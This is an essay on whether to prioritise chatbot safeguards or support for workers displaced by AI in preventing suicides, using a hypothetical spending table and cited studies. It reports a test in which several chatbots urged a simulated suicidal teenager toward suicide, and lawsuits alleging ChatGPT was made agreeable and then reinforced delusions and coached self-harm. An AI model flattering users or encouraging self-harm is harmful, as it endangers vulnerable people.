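Effort should go where the next unit of it would prevent the most harm, which may not be job loss even if job loss is the larger source of harm. In a hypothetical country, job loss causes 500 deaths a year and chatbots cause 50. The table shows how many deaths each successive $10 million would prevent.

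| Spending | On chatbot safeguards | On help after job loss |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 5 | 1 |
| Second $10 million | 2 | 1 |
| Third $10 million | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each further $10 million | 0 | 1 |

The first $20 million should go to reducing harm from chatbots, even though job loss kills ten times as many people. After that, spending on help with job loss does more good. A country with $50 million should spend $20 million on chatbot harm and $30 million on job loss. This would prevent 10 deaths, compared with five if it spent everything on job loss.

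In this example, most of the money still goes to job loss, as the original argument recommends, but with a budget of $20 million, none of it would. The shares of harm are the same with either budget, so they can't determine how to divide the money. The shares also overlap, because some cases of harm occur only when both causes are present.

Nobody has reliable figures for both chatbot use and job loss. For job loss, LSHTM reports that each $100 per person spent on active labour market programmes was associated with a 0.4% lower risk of suicide. In the United States, with about 340 million people, that spending would total $34 billion and prevent about 195 suicides, or roughly $170 million per death prevented. If the reduction applies to each percentage point of rise in unemployment, as in Stuckler and colleagues' analysis, a five-point rise would bring the cost per death prevented down to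 about $35 million.

Job programmes look like an expensive way to prevent suicide, but that isn't governments' main reason for running them. They may also raise incomes and reduce depression. A fair comparison has to include those benefits, as well as the drawbacks of chatbot safeguards for users, such as false alarms and less helpful answers. No company has published an estimate of how many deaths its safeguards prevent, or of the cost per death prevented.

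Research may be the best use of additional money, though none of the writers discussed here makes this argument. If a $5 million study showed that chatbots cause about 1,000 deaths a year rather than 10, funders could redirect far larger budgets in response. The case for research is weaker when a safeguard is cheap and almost certainly useful, since a company would adopt it whatever the study found.

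### Who can act

Developers control how chatbots behave, while governments control benefits, training and the rules on dismissal, so the argument also rests on a mistaken assumption that someone is dividing a single budget. Moving OpenAI engineers off work on suicidal users, for example, would not give job centres more advisers.

Employers also have some control, because they decide whether to replace people, how much notice to give and whether to find them other work. Baber and colleagues describe a study of downsizing in four European countries. Workers who were supported in moving to other jobs within the company seemed to have no greater risk of psychological ill health, while those who became unemployed had more anxiety and depression. Employers may have chosen to keep healthier workers, but the finding suggests that much of the harm depends on what happens after a job disappears.

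Governments can also increase displacement without intending to. Baber and colleagues argue that Britain's higher payroll taxes, higher minimum wage and stronger employment rights make staff more expensive, and so may encourage employers to use AI instead. They recommend assessing how every AI-related policy affects mental health. But a payroll tax is not an AI policy, so the assessments would have to cover tax and employment law too to include their own example.

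Some resources can go to either pathway. A research funder can pay for a study of layoffs or a study of chatbots, and a charity can train job-centre staff or run a helpline. Legislators have limited time to divide between the two. All of them have to set priorities, and they should ask what others are already doing. If a government is about to spend billions on retraining, a charity's $1 million would probably do more elsewhere. A government could also connect the budgets by taxing AI companies to pay for unemployment benefits.

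### The case for putting job loss first

The psychiatrist Andrew Brown makes a strong case in Psychiatric Times for treating AI-related job loss as a public health problem. Brown argues that work provides structure, mastery, social contact and dignity as well as income, so a universal basic income would meet only one of many needs. Therapy and medication can ease a patient's distress but can't restore the activity that work provided. Brown wants responses on the scale of the Great Depression's public works, and adds that longer-term risks follow the initial shock if unemployment lasts (*The Future of AI and Job Loss*, Psychiatric Times, 2026).

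Many retired people live well without jobs, but retirement is usually expected, comes with a pension and doesn't suggest that a person has failed. Brown also accepts that the activity doesn't have to be paid work, as long as it gives people a purpose and some link between effort and reward.

The forecast is a weaker part of the case. Brown sees a "very high risk" that new jobs will not appear fast enough, citing a simulation by Occhipinti and colleagues. Its results depend heavily on assumed rates of job creation. Frances and Ramos are concerned with products people use now. It might seem wrong to neglect a person in danger today for the sake of someone who may lose a job in 2030.

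Uncertain harm still counts, though. If there is a 10% chance that AI will raise unemployment by ten points, the expected number of extra suicides is the same as if unemployment were sure to rise by one point, about 630 a year by Ruhm's estimate. Benefit systems also take years to change, so waiting for mass unemployment could mean acting too late. Governments could prepare by passing laws now that extend benefits automatically when unemployment rises, which would cost little if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

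### The case for putting chatbots first

Frances and Ramos want immediate action on chatbots. They describe a test in which a psychiatrist, posing as a desperate 14-year-old boy, talked to ten chatbots, several of which urged suicide. They argue that companies put engagement ahead of safety and excluded mental health professionals from training the models. They propose a regulator like the one for medicines, with testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

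Their evidence shows that serious failures happen, but not how often. They searched academic databases and news reports for harmful incidents involving about 30 chatbots, so they would have found few of the conversations that went well. They want approval to be compulsory before release, although they say the existing process is so slow that chatbots are obsolete by the time they pass. Making it compulsory could leave people using older, less safe models for longer. A trial of ordinary size would also miss rare harms, so monitoring after release would probably be more valuable than testing before it.

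The risk to children strengthens the case. According to a 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times, chatbots are dangerous for children and for adults with severe mental illness, though they may help adults with milder problems. Children are less able to judge what a chatbot tells them. Someone who dies at 15 also loses about twice as many years of life as someone who dies at 50, so counting years instead of deaths would roughly halve the break-even number if all the chatbot deaths were among teenagers. However, job loss also harms children through their parents, and someone with severe depression may cope no better with a benefits office than with a chatbot.

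### Responsibility and economic gains

In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and coached people to harm themselves. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share the same lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages, so they don't amount to eight independent investigations. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says that no system can be perfect and that it has strong protections for young users. In August, the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls.

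If the states are right, OpenAI's duty to fix its product doesn't depend on how many people lose their jobs. A carmaker has to fix faulty brakes even though smoking kills more people. This is a good reason for developers to work on chatbot safety even if job loss does more harm. It is little help in deciding how a government should divide its own spending, because responsibility determines who should pay for a remedy, not which remedy prevents the most harm.

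Responsibility is harder to assign for job loss than for harm from chatbot use. An insurer may replace its claims team because its competitors have already done so and its customers want cheaper policies. An attorney general can sue a chatbot company, but there is no defendant for a general fall in hiring. Because laid-off workers often have nobody to hold liable, government support is more important for them. Companies still bear some responsibility, since a developer that advertises its software as a replacement for staff can foresee the layoffs, and an employer chooses how to carry them out.

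The wealth AI creates is not a reason to discount these harms if displaced workers don't share in it. Suppose AI adds $10 billion a year to other people's incomes and costs displaced workers $2 billion. The country could repay the workers in full and still be $8 billion better off, but if nobody repays them, the gain does nothing for their mental health.

In *Warning*, Frances calls chatbots useful for most users, who have everyday problems or milder disorders, but dangerous for a minority with more severe disorders. Withdrawing chatbots altogether would protect the minority but take a useful tool away from the majority, so measures aimed at delusional or suicidal conversations would probably do more good overall.

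### Competition for attention

In *The overlooked global risk of the AI precariat*, an essay for the World Economic Forum, Aziz argues that governments have planned for innovation and retraining but left the psychological toll of job loss "largely unaddressed". Aziz proposes an "AI Anxiety Index" to track how displacement affects well-being, and centres that would combine retraining with mental health care. News stories about chatbots may worsen this neglect, because harm linked to a chatbot is easier to report. When a teenager dies after talking to one, a journalist can identify the victim and the company and quote the transcript, whereas a graduate who never hears back from employers may not know that AI was involved.

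It is also reasonable to have the opposite worry, that forecasts of mass unemployment could distract legislators from products that are harming people now, though none of these writers raises it. An AI company might prefer a debate about the economy in 2035 to one about its chatbot's recent replies.

Neither worry has much evidence behind it, because nobody seems to have measured whether attention to one pathway reduces attention to the other, and it could even have the opposite effect. Baber and colleagues discuss both pathways in a short commentary and find that governments have neglected the mental health effects of AI in general. They would like Britain to create a public health agency. Such an agency could monitor chatbot harms and job losses together, and might notice people affected by both whom separate agencies would miss.
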